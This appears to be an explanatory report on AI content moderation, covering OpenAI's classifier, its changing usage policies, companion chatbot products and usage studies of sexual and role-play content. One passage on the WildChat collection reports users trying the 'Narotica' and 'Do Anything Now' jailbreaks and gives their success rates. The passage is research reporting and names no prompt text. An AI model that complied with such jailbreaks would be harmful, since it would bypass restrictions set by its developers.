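Markov and colleagues first defined five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and divided some of them by severity. Sexual content had four levels. The lowest was non-erotic material such as sex education, which they did not want to flag. The next three, in increasing severity, were erotica depicting nothing illegal, sexual acts that could be illegal in real life, and any sexual content involving minors. The finished classifier scored text for eight categories,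 the five broad ones plus sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence.

People then had to label examples. They needed detailed instructions, because annotators who relied on their own judgement labelled similar texts differently, which made it harder for the model to learn. Accuracy on a random sample was a poor check of their work, since an annotator who marked every text "safe" would be right about 97% of the time while missing all the undesired texts. For each category, the researchers therefore checked ten texts that annotators had labelled undesired, to find false alarms, and ten that the model scored as likely to be undesired, to find misses.

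At first, some categories had almost no examples to label, so the researchers had GPT-3 write artificial ones from templates, such as a forum post about self-harm by a teenage girl's friend that had to include the word "camera". They also used public collections of abusive text, but these texts were short, often came from Twitter or Wikipedia, and were not much like OpenAI's traffic.

The researchers solved this by using customers' own text, which they selected by a method called active learning. The current version of the classifier scored a large random batch, 500,000 texts per round in the published experiment, and the researchers sent a small selection to annotators for labelling. They picked some texts at random, some because they had high scores, and some because their scores were close to 0.5, which meant the classifier was unsure. They then trained a new version on the results and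 repeated the process. About 40% of the texts selected this way were undesired, compared with 3.4% of those chosen only at random, so the annotators spent less time on harmless text.

A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples and 69,000 artificial ones scored 0.726 on sexual content in live traffic and only 0.086 on self-harm, on a precision-recall measure where 1 is perfect. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from customers raised the scores to 0.943 and 0.621. A training technique meant to make public examples more useful for live traffic helped a good deal with self-harm when the training data included no labelled customer text, but hardly at all when it did.

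OpenAI needed annotators to read some of its customers' text to build a good filter. Markov and colleagues write that they masked personal information and obtained consent from every customer whose data they used, meaning the developers rather than the people using their apps. Latitude had complained in 2021 that a labelling contractor received AI Dungeon stories without Latitude's permission, so either OpenAI's practice had changed or the two companies disagreed about what Latitude had agreed to.

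The classifier also learned unintended associations. Early versions rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Another version did the same with "all immigrants", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were hateful. The researchers reduced such errors by adding pairs of harmless and hateful sentences with the same structure, but they could not eliminate them. The word "her", for example, could still raise a text's score for sexual content. The classifier also handled deliberate misspellings poorly, and only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English.

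### Why an accurate classifier raises so many false alarms

A filter flags text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad text but also flags more harmless text. In March 2021 OpenAI said it had set its first, much cruder filter to err on the side of caution, which meant more false alarms. Steven Adler, the former head of product safety, called the early filter "really, really inaccurate" in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. One of his first projects was to adjust its thresholds, which made it better at enforcing the rules and less of a nuisance to customers.

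No threshold gets around the problem that most of the text is harmless. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the text that belongs in a category and wrongly flags only 1% of the text that doesn't. These accuracy figures are invented, but the shares of each category in the table come from Markov and colleagues, who found hateful threats in only 0.017% of sampled prompts. In a million texts, the results would look like this:

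| Category | Real cases | Caught | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 14,900 | 13,410 | 9,851 | 58% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2,400 | 2,160 | 9,976 | 18% |
| Hateful threats | 170 | 153 | 9,998 | 1.5% |

The classifier is equally accurate in all three rows. The number of false flags barely changes because they come from the huge amount of harmless text, but the number of real cases falls from thousands to 170. A reviewer who took one minute to check each flag for hateful threats would need about 169 hours to find 153 of the 170 real cases.

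If OpenAI then raised the threshold so that the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless text but caught 70% of the threats instead of 90%, the false flags would fall to about 1,000. The classifier would catch 119 threats and miss 51 instead of 17, and about nine in ten flags would still be wrong. This is a strong reason against banning anyone automatically on the basis of one flag, as Latitude had done. Several flags on one account are better evidence, but a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes, so a website about immigration law could collect many false flags.

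The table also quantifies the practical advantage of banning all erotica. Most flags for sexual content involving minors would be wrong, but a provider that bans all sexual content can act on the flags in the first row.

### How the rules changed

OpenAI's changelog of its usage policies starts on 26 February 2021, with the ban on tweet and Instagram generators. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that also sold language models through an API, had a different rule. Its *Responsible use* allows a Twitter bot if a person checks each tweet, but forbids automatic posting to any public site where more than 100 people might see it. This rule seems better targeted at spam, since a tweet generator is much more useful to a spammer if it can post by itself.

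At this stage OpenAI mostly regulated types of product. Adler recalled that when he joined in December 2020, the company had no content policy, only a set of uses that it prohibited or allowed under certain conditions. On 15 November 2021 it added a content policy covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. Three days later it ended the waiting list for API access.

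OpenAI defined adult content as material that is "meant to arouse sexual excitement" or that promotes sexual services, with an exception for sex education and wellness. It said it was prohibiting this content because its system could not yet "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use", and that it intended to allow acceptable uses in some categories as the system improved. This explanation is only a sentence or two long, but it is better evidence of OpenAI's reasons than anything written years later. It fits Adler's recollection that the company lacked the tools to manage erotica safely, but it doesn't mention emotional attachment, which Adler later described as the real concern.

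Developers still needed approval before they launched a product. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a guide for GPT-3 developers, an app counted as live once more than five people received its output, even if they all worked for the same company. OpenAI could revoke a developer's key without warning for launching an app without approval. The review form required details of the app's users and safeguards, and a video of the app in use that included its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI aimed to reply within two business days.

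In June 2022, OpenAI, AI21 Labs and the Canadian language model company Cohere published *Best practices for deploying language models*, which recommends three principles to other companies. The first is to prohibit misuse by publishing rules against harms such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grassroots support) and building systems to enforce them. The second is to reduce unintentional harm by testing models, correcting harmful behaviour and documenting known weaknesses. The third is to work with others, which includes building diverse teams, disclosing lessons about misuse, and treating data labellers decently, for example by letting them opt out of a task.

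Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent statements supporting the recommendations, which were easy to support because they contain no numbers, deadlines or means of checking whether anyone follows them. They also don't cover sexual content, children or companionship, although OpenAI had spent much of the previous year dealing with AI Dungeon. Percy Liang, who directed a Stanford research centre that studied language models, welcomed the recommendations as a first step but wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society to help write the next ones.

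The recommendations list approving applications in advance as one way for a provider to enforce its rules, but OpenAI stopped requiring this approval within five months. In August 2022 it released the new classifier to developers for free as the Moderation endpoint. On 25 October it let developers launch as soon as they had submitted an application, if they complied with its policies. The simplified form asked for a description of about two sentences, a short video, and confirmation that the developer was sending an identifier for each end user. On 9 November OpenAI dropped registration as well and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring. In February 2023 it merged its rules on uses and content into a single policy.

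### What OpenAI gained and lost

OpenAI's explanation is preserved in a thread on its developer forum, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. OpenAI expected monitoring to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". Ending registration obviously reduced friction. OpenAI published no comparison to show that monitoring would prevent more misuse, but there is a good case that it would. A developer could rewrite the system prompt the day after approval, and monitoring, not advance review, alerted OpenAI to the stories about children in AI Dungeon.

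Advance review would also have been hard to keep up. By March 2021, OpenAI had approved a little over 300 applications in nine months, about one a day. Once it abolished the waiting list, anyone in a supported country could sign up and start building.

The change let developers launch apps faster but left them less certain that their apps followed the rules. In another forum thread, *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer worried about spending months on an app and then finding out that they had misunderstood the rules. Another replied that the old process had caused long delays.

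OpenAI also lost information that it couldn't get from traffic. Its reviewers had asked who would use a product and what it was for, and could reject an idea before anyone was using it. A classifier has only the text, so it can flag a threat or a sex scene but can't detect that an app is aimed at lonely teenagers if the conversations are innocent. Review had also been a convenient time to require identifiers for end users, which OpenAI now only recommends. Since November 2026, intermediaries have again needed OpenAI's approval in advance.

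Competition may also have influenced the decision to end advance approval. Adler said on the podcast that when another AI company allowed a use without some safeguard, this was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI should allow it, because refusing would prevent little harm if customers could go elsewhere. He found this reasoning sensible in any single case, but feared that companies following it would keep undercutting one another. He was talking about permitted uses in general and didn't say whether competition influenced the end of advance approval.

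An app is also harder to refuse after it has launched. Turning it down before launch costs the provider some future income and disappoints one developer. If the provider waits until monitoring finds a problem, the app may already have thousands of users and a large monthly bill, so cutting it off means losing that income and taking away something its users rely on.

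## Companion products built on rented models, 2020–2024

A companion product is an app or device built for a continuing personal relationship with an artificial character, who may be a friend, a lover or a simulation of someone who has died. Losing access to a companion is a greater loss for users than losing access to a copywriting tool. Model providers are likely to notice companion products late, because these products are simple to make and their traffic can look ordinary.

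### How a developer makes a companion

The developer starts with a description of the character. On Project December, an early site that ran on GPT-3, users wrote one introductory paragraph and one sample line of the character's speech. Jason Rohrer, the game designer who made the site, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast CodeNewbie that beginners usually wrote too much. If the sample was a long speech, the model answered everything at length. Changing a few words of the description could turn a friendly character into one that despised humanity.

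Memory takes more work, because the developer's software sends the conversation with each request, and the conversation eventually grows longer than the model can accept. Project December dropped the oldest part, so a character that used the user's name at first might be unable to give it ten minutes later. A more elaborate product keeps facts about the user in a database and adds the relevant ones to each request. The character then seems to remember last month's conversations, although the model receives only the stored facts.

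Some developers also fine-tune a model on conversations that users liked. Most of the larger products make money from subscriptions. In Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, basic conversation was free, but users paid to make the character a partner or spouse. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) gives the price as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life, and reports that roughly half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Under a flat subscription, a user who chats for four hours a night costs the developer more than one who chats for ten minutes.

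Suppose a developer sells a companion called Nora. The system prompt describes a warm, teasing bookseller who has known the user, Daniel, for eight months and keeps her replies short. The software adds stored facts: Daniel's father died in March, he has stopped going to the Thursday quiz, and he sleeps better after they talk. Daniel types that he is home after a long day and kept thinking about last night's conversation. The model replies as Nora that she is glad he's back and wants to hear all about it.

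A content classifier would find nothing sexual, violent or hateful here, and a novelist's writing tool could send the same text. The request doesn't show whether Daniel is 15, how many hours he spends with Nora, or how the developer advertises the app. The fact about the quiz hints at a problem, but Daniel may have given it up because he was grieving, and Nora may be helping him cope.

### Which products rented their models

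Only some of these products needed a provider's permission, because a developer could fine-tune an open-weight model or, with enough money and expertise, train a model from scratch. Character.AI trained its own for its service, where users invent characters and talk to them. De Freitas and colleagues put Character.AI at 28 million active users and Replika at 2.5 million, so OpenAI's usage policy never applied to a large part of this market.

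| Product | What it offered | Where the model came from |
|---|---|---|
| Project December | Characters that users described themselves | GPT-3 rented from OpenAI until September 2021, alongside GPT-2; other models later |
| Replika | A friend, partner or spouse | GPT-3 rented from 2020, then its own fine-tuned version of GPT-2 |
| Koko | Supportive messages between strangers | Rented GPT-3 |
| Snapchat's My AI | A friendly chatbot inside a messaging app | Rented GPT-3.5 |
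| Seance AI | Short conversations with the simulated dead | Rented from OpenAI |
| "Girlfriend" bots in the GPT Store | Romance | Customised versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI itself ran |
| Character.AI | Characters that users invented | Trained its own |

Koko and My AI are not companions in the strict sense, but they raise some of the same questions.

### Project December and the simulated dead

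Rohrer opened Project December in 2020 with a built-in character called Samantha, named after the artificial assistant in the film *Her*. He had heard about the computing bills that AI Dungeon's creator ran up with free demos, so he made users pay. An account cost $5 and came with 1,000 credits. A user might spend 100 credits on a character, which "died" when those credits ran out. That bought about 16 replies from GPT-3, at three cents each, or about 100 from the older GPT-2.

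In September 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian, bought an account. His fiancée, Jessica Pereira, had died of liver disease eight years earlier. According to Rohrer, Barbeau wrote a short paragraph about Pereira and gave one example of how she texted, only a line or two long. GPT-3 produced a convincing imitation from that. Newshub's *Man creates $5 AI bot to chat with dead fiancee* (2021) incorrectly reports that he trained the software on her old messages.

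Barbeau knew he wasn't talking to her, but he found that the conversations eased his grief, and he continued them on and off for a few months. Rohrer had not expected anyone to use the site like this. His wife had thought of this use a month before he heard about Barbeau, but she didn't tell him because she thought a business offering it would exploit people's grief, and she knew he would want to try it.

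The San Francisco Chronicle published Barbeau's story in July 2021. Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, and OpenAI raised objections within days of the article, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). In an email quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead*, OpenAI acknowledged that users had "found value in Project December" but required Rohrer to stop users from creating their own characters, filter sensitive topics, and monitor conversations for toxic language.

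Rohrer refused, as he considered monitoring a gross violation of privacy. He said that talking to a chatbot was the most private conversation a person could have, since nobody else was involved. By his account, OpenAI feared that a depressed user might ask a character whether to commit suicide and be told yes, or that an undecided voter might take its advice on how to vote. He told The Register that the idea of dangerous chatbots "seems laughable". OpenAI ended his access in early September 2021.

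Rohrer's privacy objection was serious, as AI Dungeon's players had discovered that spring. But he was wrong to laugh at the danger, and families have since sued chatbot companies over suicides. OpenAI had also been slow to act. Its policy required approval before launch, so The Algorithmic Bridge assumes that OpenAI had approved the site, but Rohrer said Project December had survived for about a year by "flying under OpenAI's radar".

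OpenAI's conditions did not mention simulating dead people. Removing custom characters would have prevented a simulation like Barbeau's, but also characters such as Shakespeare or a postman. That breadth fits the production review of the time, which treated open-endedness as a risk in itself. Seance AI, a later product, sold only brief simulated conversations with dead people, and Futurism reported that it ran on OpenAI's API.

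Project December also kept running after it lost GPT-3, because Rohrer had already connected it to GPT-J, an open-weight alternative. In Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025), a journalist uses the site to talk to a simulation of his father and notes that the site has run on several models. The same article describes a 2023 study in which ten grieving people told interviewers that such bots had helped them, partly because a bot never got impatient with their grief. The study had no comparison group, and its sample of ten volunteers can't be used to estimate how often a simulation makes grief worse.

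Pereira's sister asked whether mourners would have to grieve all over again if the program became unavailable. The experience of Replika's users soon provided some evidence.

### How Replika stopped renting

Replika also began after a death, when its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, launched a bot in 2016 that answered with sentences from the messages of her late best friend, Roman Mazurenko. Her company, Luka, released Replika the following year as a companion for anyone, and joined the beta test of OpenAI's API in 2020. *Bots Don't Need Social Distancing*, a 2020 report, stated that Replika had hundreds of thousands of users, who sent an average of 70 messages a day, and that Luka itself warned that the app might give bad advice to people who mentioned self-harm.

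Replika soon stopped using the API. Denis Fedorenko, a Replika engineer, explained why in a talk in Russian whose title translates as *How we gave up the OpenAI API*. GPT-3 wrote excellent replies, but Replika had to pay for them, could not experiment on the model directly, and had to comply with OpenAI's terms of use. He didn't specify which terms were a problem.

The cost alone could explain the move. Replika was handling more than 10 million messages a day. Rohrer recalled paying about six cents per thousand words, including the words he sent. If Replika had bought 5 million replies a day at that rate, with only 100 words sent and received for each, it would have paid $30,000 a day. (This is an illustration, as neither company has published the bill.)

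Fedorenko's team took GPT-2, which anyone could download, and fine-tuned it on conversations from Twitter. Replika's users could vote each reply up or down, so the team compared models by the share of votes that were positive. It then trained its model further on GPT-3's old replies that users had voted up. The final version had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3, and Replika measured a higher share of positive votes for it than for GPT-3.

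Replika replaced GPT-3 with a small model trained on the GPT-3 replies that users had upvoted. A small model was sufficient because a companion mostly needs short, affectionate replies, and Fedorenko's team found that 100 tokens were enough. An upvote shows only that a user liked a reply at that moment, so a companion trained on upvotes is likely to become more pleasing, which may or may not be good for a lonely user.

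### What happened when Replika removed erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. Replika had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning. Companions that used to reciprocate sexual messages now answered "let's change the subject". OpenAI had no part in these events because Replika ran its own models.

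Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a 47-year-old man whose Replika, Lily Rose, began to rebuff him. They had been together for three years and had "married" in the app. So many people on Reddit were distraught that moderators posted suicide hotline numbers. The change also affected people who had never used the app for sex. According to TheGamer, one parent wrote that their non-verbal autistic daughter, who used Replika with filters on, had noticed a difference and missed her friend.

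Kuyda said that Luka had never positioned Replika as an app for sexual role-play. TheGamer contrasted this with the app's recent advertising. Erotic role-play was also part of the paid subscription, so Luka was earning money from this use even if it hadn't planned it. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February restore their old companions.

De Freitas and colleagues studied the reaction by collecting 12,793 posts from Reddit forums with "replika" in their names, written by 3,784 users in January and February 2023. They used software to classify the emotional tone of each post.

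| | Before the change | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with terms from a mental health dictionary | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. There was no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused the increase. Some of the extra positive posts were jokes about the new behaviour or tips for getting round the filter.

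This is good evidence that the change upset many people, but much weaker evidence of how many it harmed. Angry people have more reason to post than people who don't mind, and the number of posts had quadrupled. The dictionary search found distress in fewer than one post in a hundred, even though it counted phrases as mild as "I feel alone". When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health effects, 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles and 32 blamed the changes to Replika.

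In one survey, 101 people from Replika forums rated their relationship with the app as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, though less so than with a close family member. In another, 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn each one. A pet averaged 75, Replika 64 and a favourite brand 47. Kuyda helped to recruit this second group through Replika's official channels. Both groups were probably far more devoted than the average user, and the researchers don't claim that they were representative.

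Two experiments tested whether an update could cause grief. In the first, 320 users of companion apps imagined different scenarios for their own app. Mourning averaged 8 out of 100 among those who imagined no change, 51 among those who imagined that an update had just turned their companion cold, and 39 among those who imagined that the company also offered to bring the old companion back. In the second, 302 users imagined no change, an update that improved the companion's command of language, or an update that let it love more than 600 other users at once. Mourning averaged 14 for no change, 21 for better language and 40 for love of other users.

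Because participants were assigned to these groups at random, the differences are causal, but only for an imagined loss. The results suggest that users grieve when a companion seems to have become someone else, whether or not the update removed anything sexual. This matches the parent's story. It also complicates the reasoning of OpenAI's product safety team, which reportedly banned erotica in 2021 out of concern for people who became attached to chatbots. A ban at the outset may prevent some attachments, but removing erotica later can hurt people who are already attached.

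The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies* reports similar reactions in a study of written answers from 29 users of Replika's romantic mode. They described weddings, pregnancies and emotional breakdowns after the update. The youngest was 16, which suggests that the Italian authority's concern about minors had some basis.

Other users had the opposite complaint, that Replika wouldn't stop making advances. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analysed negative reviews of the app, and 23 of them, or 2.9%, objected to its role-play. One reviewer wrote that the character kept sexualising them even after they said they were a minor. Luka might have satisfied both groups by limiting erotic role-play to adults who asked for it, but that would have required a reliable way to tell who was an adult.

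*Me and My Bot* (2026) found that sexual role-play was the main topic of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships in Reddit's companion communities, although the crisis had also given the impression that companions are mostly about sex. Companionship and romance each accounted for about six times as many posts. Some of those forums ban explicit posts, and the researchers gave each post only one topic, so the figures show what people discuss in public, not what they do with their companions.

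### Koko and the question of consent

On Koko, one person used GPT-3 and another received its words. Koko is a service where people who are struggling get messages of support from other users. In a brief test, a helper could ask "Koko Bot", which ran on GPT-3, to draft the message, and then edit, send or reject the draft.

Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, wrote on Twitter on 6 January 2023 that Koko had supported about 4,000 people in the test. He told Gizmodo that the test had produced 30,000 messages and that Koko had stopped it after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile". According to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, he claimed that recipients rated these messages significantly higher than ones people had written alone, and that response times had halved to well under a minute. But he wrote that it "didn't work" once people learned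 that a machine had helped.

Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without telling them. Morris called that a misunderstanding. According to Gizmodo Australia, he explained that Koko told users about the bot when they signed up, and that each message carried a note saying the sender had written it "in collaboration with Koko Bot". Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, found the facts unclear but said that the test was "highly unethical" if users had not consented. The psychologist John Grohol (2023) was more critical. In *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, he doubted that Koko had followed the ethical rules for research on people, and wrote that this seemed to be the second time Morris had acted on good intentions before attending to those rules.

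Morris's two accounts are hard to reconcile. If every message carried a label, recipients could already have known about the bot when they gave the high ratings, so it is unclear what they learned later. Perhaps many had not noticed the label. Even a prominent label would not have counted as consent, because people saw it only when the message arrived. The sign-up explanation could have counted as consent if it described the test and let people refuse.

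OpenAI could not have determined from its logs whether Koko's use of the model was ethical. It would have seen requests for kind messages to unhappy people and the model's responses. The ethical problem lay in what Koko had told the recipients, who never sent OpenAI anything.

### The price cut of March 2023

On 1 March 2023, OpenAI began selling developers access to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* gives the price as $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of what its existing GPT-3.5 models cost. Willison's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* identifies the older model as text-davinci-003, which therefore cost $0.02 per 1,000 tokens.

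The saving was especially large for companions because their software sent the whole conversation to the model again with each exchange, along with the companion's description and memories. Suppose that Daniel and Nora have 30 exchanges in an hour. Each exchange adds 100 tokens to the conversation, and Nora's description and memories take up another 600. The first exchange therefore uses 700 tokens and the thirtieth uses 3,600. The developer pays for 64,500 tokens in total, although Daniel and the model have written only 3,000.

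That hour cost $1.29 at the old price and 13 cents at the new one. If Daniel talked to Nora for an hour every day, the monthly bill would fall from $38.70, nearly twice the price of a Replika subscription, to $3.87. A developer could now offer unlimited conversation for a flat fee and make money even from fairly heavy users. Replika had achieved something similar two years earlier by building its own model, but that had taken engineers and specialised hardware, while anyone with an API key could now do it.

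The new API was also easier to build on. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so Rohrer had to write code to stop it from writing the user's next line after the character's. The new model took a list of separate messages, which made much of that work unnecessary. By then OpenAI had also stopped reviewing products in advance, so developers could launch a companion without showing it to the company first.

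Snapchat was one of the first customers OpenAI presented. OpenAI described Snapchat's My AI as a "friendly, customizable chatbot". It made recommendations and wrote haiku. Whether such a product is an assistant or a companion depends largely on the user. Snapchat had 750 million monthly users, but at first only paying subscribers could try My AI.

### Girlfriends in the GPT Store

In January 2024 OpenAI opened the GPT Store, where subscribers could find GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT made by other people. A GPT was roughly a system prompt with a name and a picture, so creating one took little more than writing instructions. Bai (2024) records in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* that OpenAI reorganised its usage policies on 10 January into three lists, with separate rules for the store. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new AI store is struggling to keep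 a lid on all*, the policies banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship" and warned creators against sexually explicit or suggestive content.

People broke OpenAI's rule against romantic companion GPTs within two days of the GPT Store's opening. The Decoder's *OpenAI struggles to keep virtual romance in check* lists bots with names like "Korean Girlfriend" and "Virtual Sweetheart". Futurism later found more by searching for "girlfriend", "romantic" and "horny", and some appeared to be older than the store. OpenAI told Futurism that it removed such GPTs "as we see them" and was working on stricter enforcement. It relied on automated systems, human reviewers and user reports.

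These reports don't show how many such bots existed or how many people used them. A new store might be expected to have trouble in its first weeks, but these bots were unusually easy to find. OpenAI ran the store, the model and the user accounts, and a text search for "girlfriend" would have caught many of the bots because their creators had put the word in the title.

The wording of OpenAI's ban on romantic companionship covered GPTs but did not mention apps that developers built on the API. Nora's developer could have sold her through a separate app instead of the GPT Store, and OpenAI would have seen only messages in which a bookseller asked Daniel about his day.

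## What usage records show about sexual and companion use, 2023–2026

Nobody outside OpenAI can count how many of its customers sell a character like Nora. But several groups have studied large collections of conversations, and their figures for role-play range from well under 1% of conversations on ChatGPT and Claude to roughly 30% of the text passing through OpenRouter. These figures are compatible because the researchers observed different people, counted different units and defined role-play differently.

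### Free chatbots that required no account

The earliest of these collections is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), for which academics paid for access to OpenAI's models and let the public use them for free. They hosted two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5-Turbo and one on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share models and data. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree twice to the publication of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses.

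The researchers ran the text through OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flagged 6.05% of users' messages. Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of those flags, or about 5.4% of all users' messages. Markov and colleagues had found sexual content in only 1.49% of the text they sampled from OpenAI's API traffic, so the free chatbots probably attracted more of it than OpenAI's ordinary customers did. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. The researchers read examples that only one classifier had flagged and found that most of the flags were correct. Each classifier therefore missed many messages it should have flagged, and some of those OpenAI's missed may have been sexual.

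In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged a larger share of the models' replies than of the users' messages. After OpenAI updated its models on 27 June, the share of replies that were flagged fell sharply and stayed below the share for users' messages.

Many users tried to get around refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions. They often copied these word for word from the internet. The most common one in WildChat, "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, who sent it about 18 times each. By comparison, 531 users tried "Do Anything Now", a general-purpose jailbreak, about four times each. Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if either of two classifiers flagged the reply, which happened 62% of the time for Narotica and 16% for Do Anything Now. This measure suits sexual jailbreaks better than others,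 because a forbidden answer about picking locks, for example, wouldn't trigger either classifier.

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) later examined the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat more closely. They used o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to label each conversation based on its first three exchanges. The model labeled 34% as containing requests for fiction, broadly defined to include role-play, and 10% as containing sexually explicit material. About nine in ten of the explicit conversations were also fiction, so these users mostly wanted the chatbot to write or act out a sex scene.

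The three researchers also labelled 300 conversations by hand. Measured against those labels, the model identified 69% of the explicit conversations, and 84% of the conversations it flagged were explicit. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 12% of conversations were explicit. This estimate is rough because a sample of 300 would have contained only about 35 explicit conversations.

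Two percent of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The researchers estimate about 10,000 users, apparently counting only those who asked for fiction, so about 200 people would account for more than 150,000 conversations. Some of them, whom Gupta and colleagues call "infinite story demanders", requested versions of the same story for months. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction dropped from 34% to 7.1%. They don't give the equivalent figure for explicit conversations, but if it fell in the same proportion, it would be about 2%. The typical user therefore probably didn't come for sexual fiction, even though it was a large part of what these chatbots wrote.

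WildChat's visitors were also an unusual group. The chatbots were free and anonymous, and had looser usage limits than an ordinary ChatGPT account. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may have attracted people who wanted prohibited content and people in countries where ChatGPT was banned.

Another collection from 2023, LMSYS-Chat-1M, holds a million conversations gathered by the makers of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's classifier on 1,000 random examples from it, and the classifier flagged 3.08% of users' messages and 4.12% of replies. With about two exchanges per conversation, that is only about 60 flagged user messages, and the researchers don't say how many were sexual. The voting probably also changed what people typed, since someone comparing two chatbots has a reason to ask hard questions.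 The comparison still suggests that the share of flagged messages could be half as large on a different website, even in the same year.

WildChat has since grown to 4.8 million conversations and runs to July 2025. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) analysed its 37,845 conversations from Australia and found that self-expression became more common over time. This topic includes role-play, personal reflection and small talk, but the scheme they used has no sexual category. They also note that the public, non-toxic version of the collection omits flagged conversations. That version therefore lacks most of the sexual material.

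### What OpenAI and Anthropic counted

OpenAI's records are much better evidence about ordinary users of ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one randomly chosen message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. GPT-5-mini sorted the messages into 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no person read them. Games and role-play made up 0.4% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

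These shares are small, but ChatGPT's consumer users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If the shares for the whole period applied that month, about 10 million messages a day were games or role-play and about 50 million were about relationships or personal matters.

Chatterji and colleagues did not publish a figure for sexual content. They counted erotic short stories under "write fiction", along with bedtime stories, and probably counted a companion user's "good morning" under greetings and chitchat. All fiction made up 1.4% of messages, and adding role-play and relationship messages brings the total to 3.7%. Much of that must be neither sexual nor companionship, so the true figure is probably lower, unless many sexual or companion messages were counted in other categories.

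The researchers also excluded some of the people and conversations most likely to be relevant: banned accounts, deleted conversations, people who said they were under 18, people who had not logged in, and those who had opted out of training on their messages. People have more reason to delete an erotic role-play than most other conversations. If users had deleted 5% of all conversations and one in ten of those was role-play, role-play's overall share would rise from 0.4% to about 0.9%. The exclusions could easily hide half of the role-play on ChatGPT, but they are very unlikely to hide enough to bring its share anywhere near OpenRouter's.

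Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations with its consumer chatbot over 13 days in April 2025. Anthropic classified 2.9% of them as "affective", meaning that a person was talking to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons, such as wanting advice about a relationship. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1%, or fewer than 4,500 conversations.

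OpenAI's study doesn't mention erotic content, but Anthropic's had a separate label for it, contrary to Gupta and colleagues' complaint that recent reports from both companies omit the subject. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) defines sexual role-play as role-play with detailed descriptions of sexual acts, fetishes or fantasies, and excludes role-play with only kissing, hugging or romantic interest. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model applied the labels. Three people labelled 100 conversations by hand and agreed with the model about the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. Sexual role-play occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, so a sample of 100 is too small to establish how well the model detects it.

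Anthropic's method also removed a lot of possible sexual use before counting. It first excluded "content creation", which included stories and fictional dialogue but was not supposed to include interactive sexual role-play. WildChat's explicit conversations were mostly fiction, and a similar request to Claude for an erotic story would not have been counted. Anthropic then excluded role-plays in which the user had sent fewer than four messages, so someone who proposed a sexual scene, got a refusal and left would not have been counted either.

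Anthropic found no sign that a few heavy users accounted for its results, because no category had more than 1.15 conversations per user. This is very different from WildChat, but a random sample from 13 days would rarely include the same person many times, and Anthropic notes that the figure doesn't rule out heavy users. Anthropic also noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations sometimes turned into companionship, which the person hadn't come for.

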